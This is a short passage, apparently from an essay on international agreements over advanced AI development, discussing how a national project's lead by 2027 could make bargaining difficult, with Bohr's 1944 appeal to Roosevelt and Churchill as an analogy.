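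The date of the agreement may be the hardest part of the plan. Berg and Ho estimate that an American national project could be well ahead of the existing trend by the end of 2027, two years before the agreement. A government that had started such a project would have to bargain away its own lead. Bohr asked Roosevelt and Churchill to consider something similar in 1944, before they had a bomb to give up, and they refused.
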